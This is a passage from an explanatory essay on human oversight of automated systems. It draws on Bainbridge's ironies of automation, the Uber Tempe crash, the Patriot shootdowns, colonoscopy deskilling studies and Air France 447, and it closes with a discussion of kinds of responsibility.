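- Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.
- Where there is more time, a person can take over, given frequent practice on a simulator or a short period of manual control in each shift.

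In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge wanted machines to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, since they would stop trusting it. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

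### Complacency and being out of the loop

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it has usually worked. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews the research on complacency. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring, in air traffic control and in aviation crashes. Complacency is less severe in simple tasks, and people are worse at detecting failures when the machine seldom fails. The NTSB says that "humans are very poor at" monitoring automation for failures.

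The out-of-the-loop problem is the drop in performance when someone who has only been supervising has to take control. Complacency makes it worse, but paying attention is not enough to prevent it. A supervisor may check every screen on schedule and still lack the understanding that people get from acting on a process and seeing how it responds. Eye tracking could therefore detect much of the complacency but miss this lack of understanding.

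Complacency is sometimes a fault of character, but the limit of about half an hour on sustained attention applied even to motivated people. If a deployer's safety plan requires hours of unbroken watching, careful hiring and strict discipline cannot make people capable of it.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

A reviewer who checks 500 of a machine's decisions in an eight-hour day has just under a minute for each, even without breaks. If the machine makes one harmful error in every 10,000 decisions, the reviewer will encounter one about every 20 working days.

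Over a million decisions the machine will fail 100 times. If every failure that gets past review harms one person, the number of people harmed depends on the share of failures that reviewers catch:

| Machine's failure rate | Failures per million decisions | Share caught | Harms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | none | 100 |
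| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | none | 10 |

A deployer will find it hard to tell a reviewer who approves everything from one who catches most failures. If one decision in 10,000 is a failure, the first is right 99.99% of the time, and a reviewer who catches 90% of failures and never rejects a sound decision is right 99.999% of the time. A missed failure looks like any other approval in the records until someone traces a harm back to it.

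The last row of the table shows that a machine ten times as reliable, with reviewers who catch nothing, leaves as many harms as the original machine with reviewers who catch 90% of failures. Better automation can therefore make people worse at oversight without making anyone less safe. The danger is that a deployer will assume reviewers still catch 90% of the better machine's failures, and so expect one harm per million decisions when there may be ten.

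Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to. Two reviewers who each catch half the failures would together miss a quarter of them if their misses were independent. They may miss more, because each can check less carefully when relying on the other.

### Meaningful human control

The five conditions describe one person's position at one moment. Meaningful human control is broader and includes the people who designed the machine and those who decided to use it. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many scholars and policy-makers accepted that humans, not computers, should remain in control of the use of lethal force and morally responsible for it. They had no detailed theory of what this meant, so engineers could not design for it.

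Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory on work about free will. The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for actions that come from a process which responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
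2. Tracing: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. A fuller wording, which *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians, quotes, requires that this person have a "proper moral understanding" of the system.

Tracking differs from control as engineers usually think of it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends less on how directly a person operates the system than on whether the system's behaviour changes with that person's reasons and goals. By this standard, someone in another building may have control while the person operating the system does not.

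A hospital delivery robot could meet the tracking condition or the tracing condition without meeting the other. One robot has learned from thousands of trips to give way to patients on trolleys and bring urgent medicines first, and it adjusts when the nurses' priorities change, so it meets the tracking condition. But the firm that trained it cannot explain how it sets its priorities, and nobody at the hospital asked before putting it to work. If it leaves a patient without medicine, nobody involved understood what it might do, so tracing fails. A much simpler robot never gives way to anyone, and the manager who approved it knew that it could block a resuscitation team in a corridor. Any harm can be traced to the manager, but the robot cannot respond even when a patient's life is at risk, so tracking fails.

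The tracking condition is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict, as when a nurse wants the robot out of the way and a pharmacist wants the medicine on time. *Many roads lead to Rome* points out that someone has to establish whose reasons count, and which ones. The tracing condition has a different weakness, because a deployer may try to satisfy it by writing a name on a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn against this. If the named person lacked the knowledge, capacity or opportunity to control the outcome, holding them responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

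### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The system was driving at about 45 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. Uber gave the NTSB the car's data, from which investigators reconstructed the last seconds:

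| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Saw no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
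| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was steadily crossing the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

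The delay in braking was deliberate. Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, so the system waited one second after detecting an emergency. During that second the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system made no sound to signal that the second had begun. After the second had passed, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within a set braking limit, which was below the brakes' full capacity. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact.

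The Volvo came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched them off whenever its own system was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its factory system active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and an ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

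That left the operator, whom Uber required to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. Until autumn 2017, Uber had divided this work between two people. It then gave all the work to one person, explaining that the tablet had simplified the recording and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

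The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its data showed no interaction.

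The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by failing to assess safety risks adequately, supervise operators effectively, or take adequate measures against complacency, and it attributed these failures to a poor safety culture. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as Insurance Journal reported. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Its finding of probable cause does not assign blame, though prosecutors later charged the operator.

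Uber's test division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it still caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. During the same months, it removed the second person from the car. The risk that an operator would be distracted by a phone was foreseeable, because Uber had already seen it happen on video.

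The operator met some of the five conditions but not others. She was competent, having completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. She also had authority over the car, because she could switch off the automation at once by braking, steering or accelerating.

The operator had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment the radar first detected her, but she had poor information about the automated system. The tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, and the only alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact. How much time she had to respond depended on where she was looking. An operator who relied on the alert could not have prevented the crash, but the NTSB estimated that an attentive one would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented it.

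Almost everything therefore depended on the operator sustaining her attention, which Bainbridge thought nobody could do, and the trip had already lasted 39 minutes on public roads. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. That seems a little generous, since she put the phone in place before the drive began and chose to stream a programme. However, 73 uneventful trips may have made that choice feel safe, and a deployer that depends on attention has to plan for both lapses and choices. After the crash, Uber restored the second person and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also ended the one-second delay and kept Volvo's braking active.

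The crash is a clear failure of tracking, because the car could not respond to a person in the road. Whether tracing also failed is more arguable. Uber's engineers understood the one-second delay and had chosen it. But the delay was defensible only if operators kept watching, and the NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised how likely they were to stop.

### The Patriot shootdowns

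Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq lacked other things that oversight requires. The Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In its automatic mode, it engages targets that fit its criteria unless an operator stops it. Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft in that war, killing both crew members of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 in April.

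The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's screen had shown the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew interrogated it electronically, got no friendly reply and fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. A crew had only seconds when the system classified a target as a ballistic missile, as it did with the F/A-18.

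These operators were watching and had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked time and any independent information against which to check the screen. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the air traffic around them. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms, so they also lacked some of the competence they needed. To use their veto, they would have had to risk their lives on the computer being wrong, without any evidence that it was.

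*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes the common military requirement that an operator be "in the kill chain" as too loose, because operators have limited knowledge and little time, and the way a system presents information can bias them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes a similar point about anyone who has to supervise a machine that works far faster than people can.

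The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. This gave Patriot radars so many chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft that even a very low error rate could lead to deaths. The Board also found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software.

The operators could not have taken more time to decide, because a real missile would have kept approaching. By Bainbridge's reasoning, safeguards have to be in place before the engagement. The British inquiry considered the system's criteria for identifying such missiles too broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world and not just those that Iraq was likely to have. Narrower criteria and a working data link would have done more to protect the Tornado's crew than a second operator at the same screen.

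### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight when governments use algorithms to make decisions, and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies ask of them. Second, as a result, requiring oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm the algorithms cause. On this view, an ineffective overseer is worse than none, because without one the agency would have had to defend the algorithm.

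Arizona's rules for test cars illustrate the second flaw, though Green was writing about government decisions. From March 2018, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to give the state a written statement that, among other things, the cars could reach a safe state if the driving system failed. Companies with a person in each car were exempt, so Uber never filed one. The state had no process for verifying these statements, and one from Uber might have changed nothing, but the operator's presence meant that Uber did not have to vouch for its driving system. Bainbridge noticed the same pressure in 1983. She wrote that people would remain in high-risk systems partly because the public would not accept such systems without a human component.

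Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and would have to approve it before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this and still argue that well-designed oversight prevents harm. The NTSB took roughly that position after Tempe. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity, and it recommended requiring companies to plan for operator inattention before they get a permit to test. Uber's earlier record offers some support. Its cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Yet none of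 the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in the company's records involved one of its cars hitting a pedestrian. The operators may deserve part of the credit, although nobody knows how often the cars would have avoided a collision without them. The experiment with greenhouse gas figures suggested that successful oversight also depends on whether overseers understand what they are checking.

Green's first claim is about the oversight that existing policies prescribe, while the reply is about oversight that meets all five conditions, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The remaining dispute is whether organisations will pay for the second kind of oversight once a rule allows them to provide only the first. Uber's decision to halve the crew of its cars supports Green's position.

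A trial could test whether people can oversee the machine effectively. It would assign cases at random to the machine alone, to the machine with a reviewer working as current rules prescribe, and to the machine with a reviewer for whom all five conditions are met. It would count the failures reviewers caught and the sound decisions they wrongly changed. With one failure in 10,000 decisions, the trial would be slow. Distinguishing reviewers who catch 90% of failures from reviewers who catch half might require 20 failures in each group. That means 200,000 decisions per group, or 400 working days for one reviewer. Researchers could plant extra failures to save time, but people notice frequent failures more easily, so the trial would overstate how many failures reviewers normally catch.

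Testing the claim about legitimacy requires evidence about institutions. Researchers could compare agencies before and after an oversight rule took effect to see whether they adopted algorithms they had previously rejected as too inaccurate or unfair. They could also check whether agencies withdraw an algorithm when its reviewers turn out to catch few errors, and whether people who are harmed get an answer from the agency or are only told that a human approved the decision. An agency could do badly on these measures even if its reviewers were good, so a successful trial of reviewers would not by itself refute Green.

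Some of this evidence is easy to collect. Uber already had cameras on its operators, so before it went from two operators per car to one, it could have measured how long one person keeps watching the road.

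## Loss of human skill

Overseers need competence, which can fade without practice, as Bainbridge warned. The loss may go unnoticed until the machine stops or makes a mistake that the operator would once have caught.

### How people come to lack a skill

Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work. For example, a hospital supervisor may get worse at steering robots because he seldom has to do it. A colleague who started last week may steer just as badly, but she never learned how, because the robots already worked mostly on their own. He may need only a refresher course, while she needs full training. A test that compares people with their own earlier performance would reveal his decline but not her lack of skill.

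*Ontological deskilling*, an article on precision medicine, describes a concern that doctors who delegate tasks to machines lose chances for repetition, correction and consolidation. The loss of correction is easy to overlook because a doctor may still do the task every day. If software marks a suspicious growth before she notices it, she never finds out whether she would have seen it herself, so she may learn little about her own mistakes.

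The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea to ethics. Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) argued that autonomous weapons could cause it among soldiers, even if a human supervises the weapons. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, explains that her argument relies on Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practising them. Soldiers need examples to follow, motivation, and enough real situations in which to practise. Vallor thinks that a classroom or simulator cannot replace war, where success and failure have lifelong moral consequences. If machines do the fighting, the people who later supervise them will never have made such choices themselves.

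Hovd retells a story from former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre that shows the kind of judgement at risk. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of five or six approached Scharre's sniper team with some goats, acting as a lookout for Taliban fighters. The laws of war made her a combatant and so a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her.

Hovd doubts that soldiers gain moral knowledge only in war. If they did, civilians could not judge what armies do, and few modern soldiers would see enough combat to gain it. Vallor's own model of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who tried to stop the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. Hovd points out that growing up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism had prepared Thompson well. Hovd expects moral knowledge to disappear mainly when technology changes what an institution can do, rather than when individuals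 do not experience battle.

This objection works against the claim that moral skill comes only from the job, but not against the weaker claim that some of it does. A decent person who is new to a hospital still has to learn which delays frighten patients and which endanger them. If a robot decides who gets medicine first, a new nurse has fewer chances to make that choice and see its effect on the patient. *From data to meaning*, an article on nursing, argues similarly that nurses form practical wisdom by repeatedly judging particular cases. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, expects soldiers to lose virtues they normally acquire through repetition on the job. These are arguments about how people learn, not measurements of moral judgement before and after a machine was introduced.

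### The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies

Researchers have measured perceptual skill more directly, most prominently in colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. AI software can draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rate one percentage point higher is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the examination.

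*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for detecting polyps in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction with those in the three months after. The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

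The patients had changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. However, the records gave no reason for the examination in 37% of cases, which limits how well any adjustment could account for differences between the groups. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) expects that some difference remained. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection.

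Detection was also lower in examinations with the software on (25.3%) than before its introduction (28.4%), though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors may have become worse, with the software making up part of the loss, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points, which could be partly because its initial rate came from an unusually good period.

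Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who were used to AI became less motivated and less focused without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Such a loss of motivation and focus would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and might wear off quickly.

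Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether AI's effect on doctors' performance lasts after the AI is removed. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, this rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

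| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced |
| Unassisted examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Exposure during the later unassisted work | Still using AI on other days | AI removed |
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, with size judged by eye |
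| Unassisted detection, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 29.7% and 30.0% |

The two results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse without AI while they still use it on other days, then recover once it is removed completely. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, where a lapse of attention might matter most. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid the software little attention and not come to depend on it much.

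The Norwegian study also does not rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of detection runs from a 24% decrease to a 12% increase. From a starting detection rate of 28.3%, that is roughly a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 2. A real fall of 3 points would therefore fit both studies, as far as their different measures can be compared. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after the AI was removed. The others may have been improving with experience, which could have hidden a loss, since the last phase came on average 17 months after the first.

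A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, found that unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a published comment on the study, calls this a reassuring signal, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and test both groups unassisted during that period and for months afterwards.

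### Trainees who learn with AI

Trainees have no earlier skill to compare with, so researchers have to compare them with other trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new endoscopists at one Polish centre. Three had trained with AI and three without, each over at least 500 supervised examinations. In the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor then performed alone and without AI, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which lie flat and are easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

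This result is the opposite of what people worried about deskilling would expect. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software gave trainees constant feedback and taught them to inspect the bowel thoroughly. Even its false alarms may have helped, because checking each one makes a trainee look more closely. The AI-trained doctors did spend about a minute longer on each inspection, although inspection times were missing for 38% of examinations.

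The result is less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients suggests, because it compares only six trainees, three in each group. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one talented trainee or one good mentor could produce a gap of 5 percentage points. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors, who had already done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI, showed no clear lasting gain.

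In a letter about the Polish deskilling study, gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that AI may prevent trainees from learning to search the bowel systematically. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on, and they recommend that trainees have regular sessions without AI. Software may teach trainees what a polyp looks like while weakening their habit of searching for one, and a test of overall detection might not reveal that loss.

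### Air France 447

In their reply to letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori point out that automation has also weakened pilots' manual skills. The accident most often cited as an example is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, published its final report on the crash in 2012.

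The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer matched. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

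The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose instead. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Valid airspeed readings returned after about a minute. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three identified the stall. The recording ends 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, with the nose still up.

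Poor manual flying explains much of what happened in the first minute. The BEA listed inappropriate control inputs among the causes, and it had examined earlier flights that lost their airspeed readings in a similar way without crashing. But it found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude, or to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so the co-pilots had little chance to learn high-altitude manual flying at work and had probably never acquired the skill. They may also have lost some general handling skill through disuse, but the BEA had no earlier measurement of that skill to compare with.

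Once the aircraft had stalled, the instruments made recovery harder. The computers rejected the data behind the stall warning when measured airspeed was very low, so the warning went silent while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and reappeared, and at times showed a command to raise the nose. No display directly showed the crew the angle at which the wings met the air.

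Loss of manual skill may therefore explain only part of the accident. Better manual flying might have prevented the stall. Once the aircraft had stalled, the crew also needed to understand what was happening, and the aircraft gave them misleading signs, including a warning that practice alone would not have fixed. The BEA recommended regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display.

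### A better average that harms some patients

Suppose that AI adds 5 percentage points to a hospital's detection rate when it is available, and that doctors who have come to depend on it detect 6 points less than they used to when it is not. If it is unavailable for a share *u* of examinations, the average changes by 5(1 − *u*) − 6*u*, or 5 − 11*u* points. This is negative only if *u* is more than 5/11, about 45%. For 10,000 patients, the numbers work out as follows:

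| Examinations without AI | Extra patients with a detection, AI on | Patients with a missed detection, AI off | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 30 | +445 |
| 20% | 400 | 120 | +280 |
| 45.5% | 273 | 273 | 0 |
| 60% | 200 | 360 | −160 |

Few hospitals would tolerate software that failed 45% of the time, so on these figures the average almost always improves. But with a 5% failure rate, the 500 patients examined during outages are worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software, and about 30 of them go home with an adenoma that their doctor would once have found.

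A defender of the hospital could say that nobody knew in advance who would be examined during an outage. Every patient had a 95% chance of a better examination and a 5% chance of a worse one, and most would accept those odds. This is a fair reply if outages are random and the hospital could not reasonably have prevented the loss. It is much weaker if outages are concentrated in one clinic with old equipment, because that clinic's patients then bear most of the risk while others get most of the benefit. It also fails if the hospital doesn't tell patients that its doctors do worse without the software, since many colonoscopies can wait a week and an informed patient might choose to come back. A hospital that knows about this drop in performance and could postpone the examination or keep its doctors in practice, but does neither, has deployed the software carelessly, even if examinations are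 better on average.

Practice without AI also means fewer detections while it takes place. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of routine or simulated work with the AI switched off. If such practice fully preserved the doctors' skill, each patient examined during it would still forgo the extra 5 points. Practice on 600 of the 9,500 patients who could have had AI would give up 30 detections, as many as it saved during outages. Practice on 950 would give up about 47 and so lower the total, though it would spread the losses more fairly because no patient would do worse than before the software arrived.

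Switching the software off may not be enough, though. The Polish doctors worked without AI in 47% of their examinations after its introduction, and detection fell in those examinations. If that fall was real, working unassisted that often did not prevent it. Perhaps the doctors needed feedback as well. A hospital could run the software silently until the doctor has inspected a section of bowel, then show her anything she missed. She would get practice and correction, and the patient would keep most of the benefit of AI, but the examination would take longer. A trial would be needed to show whether this works.

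The 5-point gain also depends on the baseline. Zhou reports a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials that found detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some doctors in the groups without AI had already lost skill by using it elsewhere, which would exaggerate the benefit. Zhou replies that this is hard to establish without checking how each trial chose its doctors. Taken at face value, the Polish figures show no trade-off, because detection was lower than before whether the software was on or off.

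### Which skills are worth keeping

Deskilling is not always bad. Most people who use calculators have become slower at long division and have reasonably spent the time saved on something else. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps could concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider reallocation unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

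Depending on a calculator for arithmetic carries little risk because another one is usually within reach and a delay seldom hurts anyone. Users still need a rough sense of the answer to notice that they have pressed the wrong key. Losing the skill of celestial navigation is a more difficult case. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to find their position from the stars, then brought the subject back in 2015 out of concern that an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A ship needs only a few people who can navigate this way, whereas anyone at the controls of an airliner needs to be able to fly it by hand.

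A deployer should preserve a skill if people would need it in an emergency that cannot wait until the machine is working again and that no reliable backup can handle. Manual flying meets this test. Detecting polyps often doesn't, because the hospital can postpone the examination. Doctors still need that skill to catch the software's mistakes, such as lesions it fails to recognise. Similarly, the supervisor of the delivery robots needs to stay good at steering because the robots alert him only when they are stuck.

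Moral judgement about the machine's task is also worth keeping, even where the machine seldom fails, because someone has to decide whether the robot's priorities are still right and explain them to a patient who waited. *Deskilling dilemma* warns that clinicians who lose this ability may not recognise when an AI's suggestion conflicts with a patient's interests or values. Hovd argues that moving ethical knowledge from professionals' intuitions into rules and technology is mostly unproblematic, as long as the institution still has that knowledge. That seems right for settled questions, such as whether urgent medicines go first, but for new ones the institution still needs people who have practised making such decisions.

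In the past, new areas of human expertise have eventually replaced the skills lost to automation, but Vallor argues in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* that technical, political and economic conditions may disrupt this pattern. A deployer that claims its staff have moved on to higher skills should be able to name those skills and show that staff have time to practise them.

### Who should pay for practice

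The deployer should normally pay for staff to keep up their skills, because it chose the machine, gains from the faster or better work, and controls the rota. Practice should take place in paid working time and count as part of the machine's running cost. If staff have to practise in the evenings, the deployer keeps the savings from automation while they do some of the necessary work unpaid. Staff who lose skills may also lose power at work. As Hovd explains, the sociologist Harry Braverman used "deskilling" in 1974 mainly to describe a shift in power, in which workers lost control over production as managers and engineers took over the knowledge behind it. A doctor who can work only with one firm's software is less able to negotiate her pay or find another job.

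The designer should pay for features only it can build, such as a practice mode that records what the operator missed. Some public funding is also appropriate, especially for training. A hospital that teaches new doctors to work unassisted bears the whole cost, but another hospital can hire them the following year, so each has a reason to leave the teaching to others. A regulator can remove that advantage by requiring every hospital to measure unassisted performance. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing results with and without AI separately. If a hospital reported only the combined rate, the table above would show a gain of 445 detections but not the 30 patients who were worse off.

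## Whether anyone is responsible for the harm

### Five kinds of responsibility

People who disagree about whether anyone is responsible for a harm are sometimes using the word in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses in 1968, and later writers have revised his list. Five kinds of responsibility matter when a human-autonomy team hurts someone:

- Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. A person, a machine or an icy road can have it.
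- Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job or position. People have it before anything goes wrong, whether or not they think about it.
- Blameworthiness means deserving blame for a wrong. It requires a fault, and enough knowledge and control to have acted differently.
- Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who is entitled to ask.
- Legal liability is what the law can make someone pay or undergo.

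Liability and blame often differ. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) note in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* that criminal law follows blame more closely than civil law, which can hold people liable for harm that was not their fault.

When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the five kinds of responsibility fell on different parties:

| Kind | Who had it |
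|---|---|
| Causal | The driving system, the operator, the engineers who delayed the braking, and Herzberg herself |
| Role | The operator, to watch the road; Uber's managers, to test safely; Arizona's officials, to oversee testing |
| Blameworthiness | The operator, for streaming a programme at the wheel; Uber's managers, for relying on one person's attention after catching other operators on their phones |
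| Accountability | Uber, to Herzberg's family; Arizona's officials, to the public |
| Legal liability | In the criminal case, the operator |

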